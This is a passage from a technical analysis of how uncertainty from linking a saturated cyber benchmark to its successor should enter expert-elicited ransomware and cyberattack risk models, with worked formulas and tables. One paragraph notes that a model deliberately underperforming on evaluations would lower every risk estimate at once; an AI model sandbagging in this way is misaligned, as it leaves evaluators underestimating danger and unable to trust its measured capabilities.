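The formula is less reliable if the elicited curve bends within about two standard deviations of the estimate. It also assumes that all experts have the same slope, which was far from true in the Cybench pilot. A straight line through each expert's second-round answers rises by roughly 0.3 in log-odds per doubling for the three members of group A who answered throughout, but by only 0.1 for the two in group B. The same linking error therefore changes group A's answers about three times as much. When slopes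 differ, the formula needs the average of β² instead of the square of the average β. For three slopes of 0.3 and two of 0.1, this gives an effective slope of 0.24, compared with an average of 0.22. Simulating with one expert's curve at a time avoids both problems.

### The full simulation

SaferAI's nine risk models already have a natural place for linking error. Murray and colleagues represent each attack as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability distribution of each quantity depends on the quantities that feed into it. The benchmark result is at the root, and the factors that AI could change depend on it. The root can hold a single value or a distribution that reflects uncertainty about a model's capabilities. In the published runs, Murray and colleagues gave one task a probability of 100%. To include linking error, an analyst can replace that fixed value with random draws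 of the old-scale equivalent:

1. Draw a specification, meaning a form of the link and a choice of data, according to the chosen weights. If there are several defensible rules for scoring cheating, run a separate simulation for each.
2. Draw one bootstrap replicate of the link under that specification.
3. Draw the AI model's scatter around the link, if the estimate is for one particular model.
4. Put the model's result on the new benchmark into the link and add the scatter. This gives one old-scale equivalent, which stays the same for the rest of the run.
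5. Draw one expert at random.
6. Read all of that expert's factors at this equivalent, including the lowest and highest plausible values.
7. Draw a value for each factor from a distribution fitted to the expert's range.
8. Multiply the values. The result is a harm probability, or an annual loss if the factors include the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage.
9. Repeat steps 1 to 8 at least 10,000 times, and record the mean, the median and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.
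10. Run the simulation again with the equivalent fixed at its central estimate, so that only steps 5 to 9 remain. Divide the width of the first interval by the width of the second to get the widening factor.

Murray and colleagues already carry out steps 5 to 8. For probabilities, they fit beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a related distribution with adjustable limits. They draw all factors in a run from the same expert because one person's estimates tend to be correlated.

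The two simulations should use the same sequence of experts and the same random numbers in step 7, so that chance doesn't distort the comparison. With 10,000 runs, chance typically moves each end of a 95% interval by less than 3% of a standard deviation. To find what causes the extra width, the analyst can switch off one source at a time, for example by always using the same specification.

Step 6 requires a value at every point on the old scale, but experts answer for only a few tasks. In the ransomware study, the human experts considered five Cybench tasks, which rank 3rd, 11th, 24th, 34th and 38th out of 42 by first-solve time. Murray and colleagues round an AI model's position down to the nearest of these. In a simulation, every equivalent between the 11th and 24th tasks would give the same probability, so linking errors within that gap would have no effect, but a tiny error at its edge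 could cause a large jump. Rounding down also lowers the estimated risk on average. SaferAI's methodology allows interpolation, and the simplest way to interpolate a probability is to draw a straight line in log-odds between neighbouring tasks.

### One equivalent for all factors

The factors share the same linking error because they all involve the same AI model. If the link places that model too low, every factor that rises with capability will be too low in the same run. Giving each factor its own interval for linking error and then combining the factors as usual amounts to drawing a new equivalent for every factor. In a single run, the model could then be stronger than expected when it helps the attackers get into a network and weaker than expected when it helps them move through it.

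Suppose K factors each change by b on a logarithmic scale for every doubling of first-solve time. Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms, so a shared error of one doubling changes the logarithm of the total by Kb. The standard deviation of the total is then

Kbσ with one shared error, and √K × bσ with independent errors.

Separate draws for each factor therefore understate the contribution of linking error by a factor of √K, because errors in different factors partly cancel. With nine factors, the estimated contribution would be a third of its correct size.

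In an invented example, a typical linking error (one standard deviation) multiplies or divides each of ten factors by 1.1. The table shows the effect on their product, leaving out the experts' uncertainty.

| How often the simulation draws a linking error | Typical error in the total | 95% interval extends in each direction by |
|---|---|---|
| Once per run | a factor of 2.6 | a factor of 6.5 |
| Once for each of two benchmarks, with five factors each | a factor of 2.0 | a factor of 3.7 |
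| Once for each factor | a factor of 1.35 | a factor of 1.8 |

The middle row resembles SaferAI's models, in which some factors depend on Cybench and others on BountyBench. It assumes that the two linking errors are unrelated, which is unlikely if an analyst has replaced both benchmarks with the same new one. A lucky result on the new benchmark would then raise both the Cybench and BountyBench equivalents. To preserve this correlation, the analyst can fit both links to the same bootstrap sample and draw them together.

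Drawing the equivalent once also preserves one of the main advantages of the Bayesian network. Murray and colleagues ask experts how likely each step is to succeed, given the AI model's benchmark result and that the previous step succeeded. They point out that the benchmark result helps account for the correlation between steps, since a more capable model improves several of them at once. If each factor had its own equivalent, the simulation would lose this part of the correlation.

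A step that nearly always succeeds adds little error, because the slope on the logarithmic scale for a probability p is β(1 − p). SaferAI doesn't ask for new estimates of steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. Some factors can fall as capability rises. The simulated experts sometimes expected AI tools to hinder attackers, and in two of the nine models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected harm was lower with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. When one factor rises and another falls, a shared error partly cancels out, and drawing the error separately for each factor would exaggerate its effect.

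The number of factors also affects the widening factor. Suppose the linking error in each factor is half as large as the experts' uncertainty, which gives a widening factor of 1.12 for one factor. If the experts' errors are independent from factor to factor while the linking error is shared, the widening factor for the product is

√(1 + K × b²σ²/τ²),

where τ is now the experts' uncertainty about the logarithm of each factor. For ten factors, this is √(1 + 10 × 0.25) = 1.87. A linking error that seems negligible for one step can therefore account for much of the uncertainty about the whole attack. The experts' errors are probably not independent, though, because someone who gives high values for one step may do so for others. If they were fully shared, the widening factor would stay at 1.12, so the true value should lie somewhere in between.

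The same reasoning applies when an analyst adds up the losses from several kinds of attack. All nine risk models should use the same equivalent in a given run, or the total will look too certain. Murray and colleagues describe a similar problem with the evaluations themselves. If evaluators fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model deliberately performs badly, the estimated risk will be too low in every risk model at once. They expect the probability of this happening would matter more than any other number in the analysis. With a link, either problem lowers the result on the new benchmark and so lowers the equivalent that all factors share.

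### How linking error changes the mean

Linking errors don't cancel out in the average harm probability, even if they are as likely to be too high as too low, because the conversion from log-odds to probability is curved. For example, log-odds of −3 correspond to a probability of 4.7%. The probability is 1.8% one unit lower and 11.9% one unit higher, which gives an average of 6.9%. If the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, the mean is also about 6.9%, almost 1.5 times the original 4.7%.

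For moderate errors, the change in the mean is approximately

½ × β²σ² × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

Linking error raises the mean when the probability is below 50%, leaves it unchanged at 50% and lowers it above 50%. In the earlier example, with a probability of 40% and βσ = 0.5, the mean rises by only 0.6 percentage points. The relative effect is largest for rare harms. With an error of one log-odds unit, the mean of a very small probability rises by up to 65%.

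The experts' own uncertainty also shifts the mean, so the right comparison is with the simulation that holds the link fixed, which already includes this shift.

The effect grows when factors multiply. In the example with ten factors, linking error raises the mean of the total by 57% if the simulation draws one error per run for all factors, but by only 5% if it draws a separate error for each. Separate draws would make the interval too narrow and the expected loss too low.

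An analyst who reads the probability off the curve at the best estimate of the equivalent gets a value close to the median. SaferAI's models calculate expected annual losses, so the mean is the right figure to use. In the 4.7% example, using the value at the best estimate would understate the expected loss by about a third.

A worse link leads to a higher estimate of risk because an AI model whose position is uncertain could be much more capable than the best estimate, and the additional harm in that case outweighs the reduction if it is less capable. A serious objection to using the mean is that it depends heavily on unlikely values. In the same example, the 16% of draws more than one standard deviation above the centre contribute about 45% of the mean. A few dozen overlap models provide little evidence of how often such large errors occur, so the analyst should report the median as well.

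### When experts have already allowed for the doubt

The simulation would count part of the scatter twice if the experts had already allowed for it when they gave their ranges. They may have done so, because the old benchmark is an imperfect measure of the skills an attacker needs.

SaferAI's instructions make such an overlap likely. Murray and colleagues encourage experts to consider the broader capabilities an AI model would have if it could solve a given task, not just the skills for that task. They also tell simulated experts that a large difference between the benchmark task and the attack step should increase the uncertainty, but need not reduce the estimated chance of success. In the pilot, groups A and B disagreed about this question. Expert 1 in group A described Network Tools as a "toy" example, and expected an LLM that could solve it to be less effective on more complex programs.

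A simple calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose an AI model's position on each benchmark equals its general hacking ability plus a benchmark-specific deviation with a variance of 0.5 squared doublings. The scatter between the two benchmarks then has a variance of 1. Suppose also that the danger depends only on general ability, and that the experts widened their ranges by the equivalent of 0.5 in variance because they knew Cybench measures general ability imperfectly.

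The simulation adds the scatter to the experts' allowance and gets a variance of 1.5. But the new benchmark also measures general ability directly, with a variance of 0.5. The simulation counts the deviation specific to Cybench twice, when it shouldn't count it at all because nobody is using a Cybench result. The resulting standard deviation is 1.22 doublings, when it should be 0.71.

This problem affects only the scatter. The experts could not have allowed for errors in a line that someone would later fit to 24 AI models, so the standard error of the line and the specification uncertainty belong in every simulation. The analyst can run the simulation with and without the scatter and report both results. Written reasons like those from the pilot can help show which result is closer to what the experts meant.

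### Above the experts' highest level

The pilot's estimates stop at 330 minutes because Murray and colleagues considered the four Cybench tasks with longer first-solve times less relevant to malware. Beyond 330 minutes, the harm probability depends on how the analyst extends the curve. A standard error of linking does not cover this dependence, which would remain even if the AI model's position were known exactly.

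Many runs can fall outside the experts' range even when the best estimate lies within it. In the earlier illustration, the link placed an AI model at four hours, with a total standard deviation of 1.48 doublings. If the errors follow a bell curve, 38% of the simulated equivalents will be above 330 minutes. Bootstrap replicates in which the data put no upper limit on the equivalent should be grouped with these runs.

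The harm probability depends heavily on how the curve is extended. The average estimate in the pilot was 58% at 330 minutes. If the curve stays flat from there, the probability for an AI model that can solve Cybench's 24-hour task is also 58%. The probability is 68% if the curve continues at its average slope of roughly 0.2 log-odds per doubling, and 91% if it continues at the steeper slope between the last two tasks.

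The experts' comments contain arguments for both flat and steep curves. In the ransomware study, some pointed out that the main obstacle for a new criminal is joining an established ransomware group, which AI does little to change. One group, LockBit, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others argued that gaining administrator rights depends mostly on how well the victim has secured its systems. On the other hand, several of the pilot's experts thought that the two hardest exercises were much harder than the rest. For attacks on large infrastructure, the simulated experts often described narrow bottlenecks and expected much greater capabilities once AI had overcome them.

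The experts' uncertainty should also grow beyond the last task. In the ransomware model, the human experts' estimates of total risk gave more weight to extreme values as the AI model became more capable. An analyst who extends the curve with a constant τ assumes that the experts would be as sure about a level they never considered as about one for which they gave estimates.

A reasonable minimum is to run the simulation with both a flat and a rising extension beyond the highest capability level the experts assessed, and to report the share of runs that exceeded that level. If greater capability never reduces the danger, the flat extension gives a lower limit on the probability of harm. When most runs exceed the experts' highest level, the result mainly reflects the analyst's assumption, and its interval is weak evidence of what the experts believed.

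### When the new benchmark measures a different skill

The simulation also assumes that a given old-scale equivalent always corresponds to the same level of danger. This holds if the two benchmarks measure the same skill, or if the different skills they measure keep rising together as they did among the overlap models. If the successor tests a different skill, the same equivalent can correspond to a different level of danger, even if the link fitted the overlap models well.

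Suppose the log-odds of harm rise by 0.3 for each doubling in skill at exploiting real software and by 0.1 for each doubling in skill at puzzles. Among older models, the two skills rose at the same rate, so the experts' curve has a slope of 0.4 per doubling. The old benchmark tests puzzles, while the new one tests exploitation. A new model is three doublings better than its predecessor at exploitation but only one better at puzzles.

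| Method | Estimated improvement (doublings) | Increase in log-odds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| New benchmark and link | 3 | 1.2 |
| Old benchmark, if it still worked | 1 | 0.4 |
| True effect | – | 1.0 |

The link places the AI model two doublings too high on the old scale, which is a large linking error. Yet the link gives a much more accurate estimate of the danger than the old benchmark would. If puzzle skill had mattered more for the harm than the other skill, the link would have made the estimate worse. We cannot distinguish these two cases by comparing the link with actual results on the old benchmark, because that comparison contains no information about harm.

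SaferAI's ransomware study suggests that the choice of benchmark affects experts' estimates, which rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. Murray and colleagues suggest that BountyBench may be more relevant to the factors that use it, but the five BountyBench tasks may also have covered a wider range of difficulty. The experts estimated different factors with each benchmark, so the comparison cannot establish whether the choice of benchmark caused the difference.

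Even within one benchmark, models at the same position can have very different skills. OpenAI's o3, working through a coding tool, solved five BountyBench tasks, which rank 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 in SaferAI's order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than that. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. Another model could reach the same position by solving exactly the 14 easiest tasks, and it might be useful to attackers in quite different ways.

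One partial remedy is to use a separate link for each group of factors. CyberGym's tasks involve vulnerabilities in real software, so they resemble BountyBench more than Cybench's cryptography exercises. An analyst could replace BountyBench with CyberGym and look for another successor to Cybench. BountyBench has no first-solve times, however, so the analyst would have to link CyberGym to positions in SaferAI's difficulty ranking, where tasks may not be evenly spaced. Murray and colleagues suggest combining several benchmarks into one underlying measure of capability, but leave this for future work. Experts would still have to judge how much each skill contributes to the harm.

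## How much the interval widens

To calculate the widening factor for a real case, an analyst can take the slope of the elicited curve and the experts' uncertainty from the Cybench pilot, but the linking error has to come from the earlier illustration with 24 invented overlap models. With these inputs, linking error widens the interval for one attack step by between almost nothing and 43%, depending on how good the link is and what the analyst counts as the experts' uncertainty.

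### The panel's slope and spread

The illustration placed an AI model at a first-solve time of four hours. The task Just Another Pickle Jail has almost the same first-solve time (244 minutes), so the experts' answers for it can stand in for their answers about the model. Experts 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 gave second-round estimates for both this task and the easiest one (7 minutes), which is 5.12 doublings lower. Each expert's slope is the rise in log-odds between the two tasks, divided by 5.12.

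| Expert | Group | Probability at 7 min | Probability at 244 min | Log-odds at 7 min | Log-odds at 244 min | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 28% | 60% | −0.94 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 3 | A | 28% | 55% | −0.94 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 4 | A | 28% | 60% | −0.94 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 5 | B | 25.5% | 33% | −1.07 | −0.71 | 0.07 |
| 7 | B | 25.5% | 33% | −1.07 | −0.71 | 0.07 |
| Average | | | | −1.00 | −0.08 | 0.18 |

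At 244 minutes, the average log-odds of −0.08 correspond to a probability of 48%. The five values have a standard deviation of 0.58, so the standard error of their mean is 0.58/√5 = 0.26.

The standard deviation measures how far a single expert's estimate typically is from the panel's average. SaferAI's simulation picks one expert at random in each run, so its intervals include this disagreement in full. The standard error measures how far the panel's average would typically move if SaferAI repeated the workshop with five other experts. The standard error suits an analyst who believes the average of a very large panel would be close to the truth. An analyst who thinks any one of the five could be right should use the standard deviation.

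The pilot's experts gave a single number for each task, so both measures leave out each expert's own doubts about that number. Including those doubts would increase the experts' uncertainty and make the widening factors smaller.

### One attack step

The next table applies the formula from the previous section to the four linking errors from the illustration. It shows 95% intervals around 48%, calculated from unrounded slopes and spreads.

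| Linking error (doublings) | What it includes | Widening factor, experts' spread | Interval | Widening factor, panel mean | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 23–74% | 1 | 36–60% |
| 0.20 | Standard error of the line, at the average overlap model | 1.00 | 23–74% | 1.01 | 36–61% |
| 0.66 | Standard error of the line, three standard deviations higher | 1.02 | 22–75% | 1.10 | 35–62% |
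| 1.10 | The same, plus specification uncertainty | 1.06 | 22–75% | 1.26 | 33–64% |
| 1.48 | The same, plus the model's own scatter | 1.10 | 21–76% | 1.43 | 31–66% |

Even the largest linking error is small compared with the experts' spread. An error of one doubling changes the log-odds by 0.18, or the probability by about 4.5 percentage points, while experts 1 and 5 gave 60% and 33% for the same task. At the panel's average slope, the link would have to be wrong by 6.2 doublings to change the probability that much, which is more than the 5.6 doublings between the pilot's easiest and hardest tasks.

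Linking error matters more relative to the uncertainty in the panel mean than to the spread among experts, because averaging over five experts reduces the effect of their disagreement but not the linking error. Linking error equals the uncertainty from expert disagreement in the panel mean at 1.45 doublings, but equals the spread among experts only at 3.2 doublings, which would mean misjudging the first-solve time by a factor of nine.

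More experts would therefore raise the widening factor. With 20 experts who disagreed as much as these five, the standard error of the mean would fall to 0.13, and the largest linking error would widen the interval by a factor of 2.27 instead of 1.43. The interval would still be narrower than with five experts, but linking error would account for most of its width.

The largest linking error widens the panel mean's interval by a factor of 1.43, almost exactly as much as correcting for the panel's small size does. With only five people, the t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, which alone widens the interval from 36–60% to 31–65%.

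### How independent the five opinions are

The standard error of 0.26 assumes that the five experts formed their opinions independently, but the first-round answers in the appendix of Murray and colleagues suggest that they did not. At 244 minutes, the three members of group A first gave 55%, 40% and 60%. After discussion they gave 60%, 55% and 60%, and the standard deviation of their log-odds fell from 0.42 to 0.12. The two members of group B went from 35% and 32% to 33% each.

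Meanwhile the groups moved apart, so the discussion raised the whole panel's standard deviation from 0.51 to 0.58. With the first-round answers, the widening factors for the largest linking error would be 1.07 and 1.33 instead of 1.10 and 1.43.

If each group counts as one opinion, the panel has only two independent members. The standard error of the mean is then half the distance between the group averages, or 0.52 in log-odds, and the widening factor falls from 1.43 to about 1.1. The right factor is probably between these two values, because the experts brought their own knowledge to the workshop.

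Using only the spread within a group would be a mistake. The two members of group B agree exactly at 244 minutes, so dividing by their spread would make the widening factor infinite. They reached that agreement after a conversation, so it is weak evidence of how much they know.

### Experts who trust the benchmark and experts who don't

Group A's average slope is 0.25 log-odds per doubling and group B's is 0.07, so the same linking error changes group A's answer 3.5 times as much. With the largest linking error and no other uncertainty, group A's interval runs from 40% to 74% and group B's from 29% to 38%.

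Group B doubted that hacking exercises reveal much about real malware development, so its members have little reason to care exactly where an AI model stands on Cybench. Linking error is therefore a serious problem mainly for people who think the benchmark is informative, who are also the most likely to want to keep using it.

The difference in slopes also explains almost all of the experts' spread at 244 minutes. At the 7-minute task, all five answers were within 2.5 percentage points of each other, close to the 25% starting point, but the two groups then raised their estimates at different rates. Settling the argument about what Cybench measures would remove most of the spread. Linking error would then matter more if group A was right and less if group B was.

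A widening factor can be high simply because the experts agree. At 7 minutes their standard deviation is only 0.07, so a linking error of 1.48 doublings would give a factor of 3.9. But the interval would grow from 24–30% to 18–39%, still much narrower than any of the spread-based intervals at 244 minutes. The factor should always appear with the interval.

### The slope near the top of the scale

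The slope of 0.18 is an average over five doublings, and the panel's answers did not rise evenly. The average log-odds hardly changed between 42 and 123 minutes, then rose by 0.54 per doubling between 123 and 244 minutes, three times the overall slope. The figure of 13 percentage points per doubling mentioned at the start comes from that steep stretch. A straight line through all five tasks has a slope of 0.21.

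For a small linking error around 244 minutes, the steep local slope applies. An error of 0.66 doublings would then give widening factors of 1.17 against the experts' spread and 1.69 against the panel mean, instead of 1.02 and 1.10. An error of 1.48 doublings can span both flat and steep parts of the curve, so no single slope is quite right. If the curve follows the panel's average from task to task and stays flat above 330 minutes, an error of this size typically moves the log-odds by about 0.42 rather than 0.26, and the factors are about 1.2 and 1.9. If the curve continues to rise by 0.2 per doubling above 330 minutes, they are about 1.3 and 2.2.

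Part of this unevenness is probably noise from the particular tasks. But if the two hardest tasks are much harder than the others, as several experts thought, then the curve does steepen near the top, which is the part an analyst needs for models that have saturated Cybench. The factors in the table are therefore better read as the low end of a plausible range.

### Ten steps instead of one

Suppose an attack has ten steps that share one linking error, and each step has the same slope and panel uncertainty as the malware step. The widening factor for the whole attack then depends on how much the errors in the ten panel means cancel out.

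The errors in the panel means are unlikely to be independent if the same five people answer all the questions. A workshop that happened to recruit more people like those in group A would get higher answers for every step. With a correlation of ρ between the errors in any two steps, the widening factor for K steps becomes

√(1 + [K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)] × β²σ²/τ²),

where τ is the standard error of the panel mean for one step, 0.26.

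| Linking error (doublings) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 0.66 | 1.75 | 1.32 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| 1.10 | 2.60 | 1.75 | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| 1.48 | 3.38 | 2.17 | 1.70 | 1.43 |

If the errors are fully shared (ρ = 1), the factor is the same as for one step. Even a correlation of 0.2 reduces the largest factor by more than a third. Some correlation is likely, because group B's main argument was about hacking exercises in general and would apply to most steps of an attack. Analysts of nuclear accidents call this kind of shared error a "state-of-knowledge correlation". If they ignore it, they underestimate both the average risk and its uncertainty.

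A smaller widening factor does not mean a more precise result here. With independent errors and no linking error, the 95% interval for the attack's overall probability extends by a factor of about 2.3 in each direction. The largest linking error increases this to roughly 17. With fully shared errors, the interval already extends by a factor of 14 before the analyst adds any linking error, and by roughly 43 afterwards. (These figures are approximate, and the true intervals extend further downwards than upwards.)

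### The spreads in SaferAI's larger study

The pilot covers one probability and five people. SaferAI's nine-model study covers a wider range of factors, including quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues report that the human experts in that study disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and that their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark task became harder. They point out that this could simply be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no upper limit.

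The study's appendix gives the 5th and 95th percentiles, across 100,000 simulation runs, of each factor in the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. These percentiles come from the simulated experts, and the values below assume an AI model that can do every task the study considered.

| Factor | Benchmark | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
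| Moving through the network | Cybench | 46% | 89% | 1.9 |
| Encrypting and destroying data | Cybench | 69% | 95% | 1.4 |
| Extorting a payment | Cybench | 12% | 62% | 5.1 |
| Getting into the network | BountyBench | 25% | 92% | 3.7 |
| Running malicious code | BountyBench | 23% | 90% | 4.0 |
| Gaining higher privileges | BountyBench | 26% | 95% | 3.7 |
| Recovery cost per attack | Cybench | $0.38 million | $1.53 million | 4.0 |
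| Ransom per attack | Cybench | $0.22 million | $1.28 million | 5.8 |
| Number of criminal groups | BountyBench | 5.1 | 63.9 | 12.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | BountyBench | 72 | 712 | 10.0 |

The ratios run from 4.0 to 12.5 for the quantities and from 1.4 to 5.1 for the probabilities. If the ranges follow bell curves in log-odds, the six probabilities have standard deviations between 0.65 and 1.19. All are larger than the pilot's 0.58, at least partly because these ranges include each expert's own doubts. At the pilot's slope, a linking error of 1.48 doublings would widen the ranges by only 2% to 8%.

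Much of this uncertainty has nothing to do with AI. SaferAI put the probability of getting into the network without AI help at 25% to 90%, and that of running malicious code without it at 20% to 90%, ranges almost as wide as those in the table. An analyst who reports how much AI adds to the risk, rather than the total risk, can cancel some of this background uncertainty. Linking error remains, so it would be a larger share of the uncertainty about the increase. Everyone in the pilot started from the same 25%, so the pilot's spread of 0.58 already reflects disagreement about the increase alone.

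In the same appendix, the total annual loss for a complete attack runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion, a ratio of 96. A rough calculation that combines the ranges of the individual factors gives a ratio of about 84 if their errors are independent and more than 100,000 if they are fully shared. The simulated experts' errors are therefore close to independent across factors, the case in which a shared linking error has the most effect.

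Even so, the effect is small. A model that could do every task would be about three doublings higher on Cybench than the AI of late 2025. Over that range, the low end of the total loss rises by a factor of 3.4, its most likely value by 1.9 and its high end by 1.7. If the position on BountyBench moves in step with the one on Cybench, so that a single linking error affects every factor, an error of 1.48 doublings would widen the interval for the total loss by 2% to 9%.

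The human experts expected AI to increase the total risk far more than the simulated experts did, so their curves must be steeper. If the loss had risen tenfold over the same three doublings with the same spread, linking error would widen the interval by 29%. But the human experts' estimates also spread out more at high capability levels, which would reduce the widening.

### Whether experts' ranges are wide enough

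All these comparisons depend on the experts' ranges being a fair measure of how wrong the experts could be, and there is some evidence that they are not. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average also gave wider ranges. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.80, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges when they disagreed with the group. This does not show that those experts were wrong, since the group could be wrong instead.

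Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested panels of LLMs on questions with known answers by asking them to predict how well AI agents had done on BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym. The predictions were accurate on average, but the LLMs' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On CyberGym, the errors were largest when the agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, as a new leading model would be.

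Lorenz and Fritz also repeated both of SaferAI's elicitations with LLM panels. The panels agreed with the human experts on most quantities and differed most on long extrapolations and open-ended counts, where every panel was least certain. In the ransomware study, they traced one systematic difference to an ambiguous question, and the estimates became consistent after they reworded it. A badly worded question can therefore cause disagreement that looks like uncertainty about the harm.

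If experts' ranges are too narrow, the widening factors are too high. Doubling the experts' error in the pilot would reduce the largest one-step factor for the panel mean from 1.43 to 1.12.

### Measured and invented inputs

The slopes and spreads are calculated from measured data, the experts' answers and the first-solve times, but they also depend on the choice of tasks. The four linking errors are calculated from invented inputs: 24 overlap models, a scatter of one doubling and five specifications. The ten identical steps and the correlations between them are also invented.

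The next table shows what happens if the largest linking error is half or twice as large. The last column assumes independent errors in the panel means.

| Linking error (doublings) | One step, experts' spread | One step, panel mean | Ten steps, panel means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.90 |
| 1.48 | 1.10 | 1.43 | 3.38 |
| 2.96 | 1.35 | 2.27 | 6.53 |

Halving or doubling the slope would have the same effect, because the formula uses only the product of slope and linking error. With five steps instead of ten, the factor of 3.38 would fall to 2.49, and with 20 it would rise to 4.67. The comparison with the experts' spread is fairly robust, since even a doubled linking error widens that interval by only about a third, but the ten-step factors are much less certain.

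A real link gives a rough check on the invented errors. METR tested seven AI systems on both the old and new versions of its task suite. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) fitted a line to their time horizons, measured in doublings. The slope was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, and leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.13 to 1.28. The interval implies a standard error of about 6% of the slope. For a system three doublings above the average on the old scale, uncertainty in the slope alone would contribute an error of almost 0.2 doublings.

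That is about the size of the smallest invented error, but the two versions come from the same organisation and measure the same kind of result. The error should be larger for a link from CyberGym to Cybench, which differ in tasks and scoring.

Costa's slope also shows how large an error a wrong specification can cause. An analyst who assumed that the new version shifted all results by a constant amount, which means a slope of 1, would place the same system, three doublings above the average, 0.6 doublings too high. The form of the link mattered even more for six models with results on both MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Costa found a slope of 0.98 in log-odds but 1.31 in plain percentages. Given such differences between reasonable methods, the invented specification uncertainty of 0.87 doublings does not look excessive for a model well beyond the overlap.

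## What published work reports and what it leaves out

SaferAI's published intervals for cyber risk contain no linking error because its researchers did not link benchmarks. They applied the experts' estimates only to AI models with results on the original benchmarks. Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI do link benchmarks, but they report only part of the linking error and do not estimate harm.

| Publication | Link between benchmarks | Standard error for the link | Bootstrap over AI models | Comparison of specifications | Linking error in a harm estimate | Relevant parts |
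|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, methodology | No | No | No | One related check | No | Sections 3.4.1, 3.5.2 and 3.6.2 |
| Murray and colleagues, nine risk models | No | No | No | No | No | Sections 2.4.1, 4.7 and 5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Yes | No, but error bars from a sensitivity test | No | Yes | No harm estimate | Sections 3.1 and 3.2.1, Appendix E |
| Epoch AI, notes on the ECI | Yes | In words only | None described | None described | No harm estimate | Answers on interpreting and updating scores |

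A study may report no linking error because it never converts results from one benchmark to another. If it does convert them but publishes an interval that omits the conversion's error, the result looks more certain than it is. Warning readers about the error in words is more honest, but it gives an analyst no number to put into a simulation.

### What SaferAI's intervals contain

In the nine-model report, Murray and colleagues use bar charts to show how AI changes the expected loss in each scenario. The error bars cover only the middle half of the simulated losses. If the losses followed a bell curve, a 95% interval would be 2.9 times as wide. The charts also divide every loss by the average loss without AI, so the error bars leave out the uncertainty about that baseline. For the human experts' ransomware estimates, a few very high values pull the average above the top of its error bar.

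All of this spread comes from the experts. Murray and colleagues explain in the methodology that the random draws reflect uncertainty about the risk model's parameters. They mention two refinements, which are using other types of probability distribution and running a nested simulation to separate lack of knowledge from chance. Neither would add uncertainty about the AI model's position on the benchmark, which the published runs fix at a single task.

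Fixing the AI model's benchmark position also excludes it from the sensitivity analysis, because a fixed value contributes no uncertainty. Murray and colleagues calculated how much the uncertainty in the total loss depends on each of four factors: the number of attackers, their attempts, the probability of success and the damage. All four contributed to a similar degree. SaferAI recommends this kind of analysis for deciding where further evaluation would be most useful, but the analysis could not show that a better estimate of the model's position was worth the effort.

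Three of the twenty entries in the nine-model report's limitations section concern benchmarks: AI models don't always solve tasks in order of difficulty, the two benchmarks may differ in relevance, and each factor depends on only one benchmark. None covers what to do when a benchmark saturates. Murray and colleagues do expect to retire and replace their risk models, but the reason they give is that criminals change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to encrypt its victims' data as well as steal it, and now increasingly just steals it.

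Leaving linking error out of SaferAI's calculations was not a mistake, but it becomes a problem when someone applies the estimates to an AI model that has saturated Cybench, such as Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. The calculations already contain a smaller conversion error. In the ransomware model, converting Claude Sonnet 4.5's percentage score into the hardest task it can solve lowered its position by two doublings of first-solve time, and the published intervals include no uncertainty about that position.

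SaferAI ran one check across benchmarks. For LLMs with known results on both Cybench and BountyBench, Murray and colleagues asked their simulated experts to estimate the increase in risk from each result. If the experts interpret the two benchmarks consistently, both results for the same LLM should produce similar estimates. The estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. At the average slope of the pilot's human panel, a linking error of about 0.8 doublings would cause a 3.6-point difference.

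The check is encouraging but weak evidence about a future link. It tested simulated experts, whose estimates may be similar simply because they respond little to either benchmark. The best scores at the time were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, so the check could not cover AI models near the top of either scale.

### Error bars that are not confidence intervals

Ho and colleagues plot model capabilities and benchmark difficulties with error bars that readers could easily mistake for confidence intervals. Each bar shows how far one capability or difficulty can move from its best estimate before the loss rises by 5%. The loss measures how badly the formula fits and consists mainly of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

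We can compare these error bars with standard errors by assuming that all scores vary independently and equally around their predictions, and ignoring the penalty. With N scores and P fitted quantities, moving one capability by k standard errors while holding everything else fixed raises the loss by a fraction of about k²/(N − P). A 5% rise therefore corresponds to

k = √(0.05 × (1,324 − 253)) = 7.3 standard errors.

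A 95% interval extends only 1.96 standard errors in each direction, and moving the estimate that far raises the loss by 0.36%. Under these assumptions, the error bars are 3.7 times as long as 95% intervals.

The length of a model's error bar also depends on data about other AI models. If the dataset grew to four times its size but one model had no new results, the total loss, and therefore 5% of it, would be about four times as large. That model's error bar would double in length, while a confidence interval would stay about the same or become slightly narrower.

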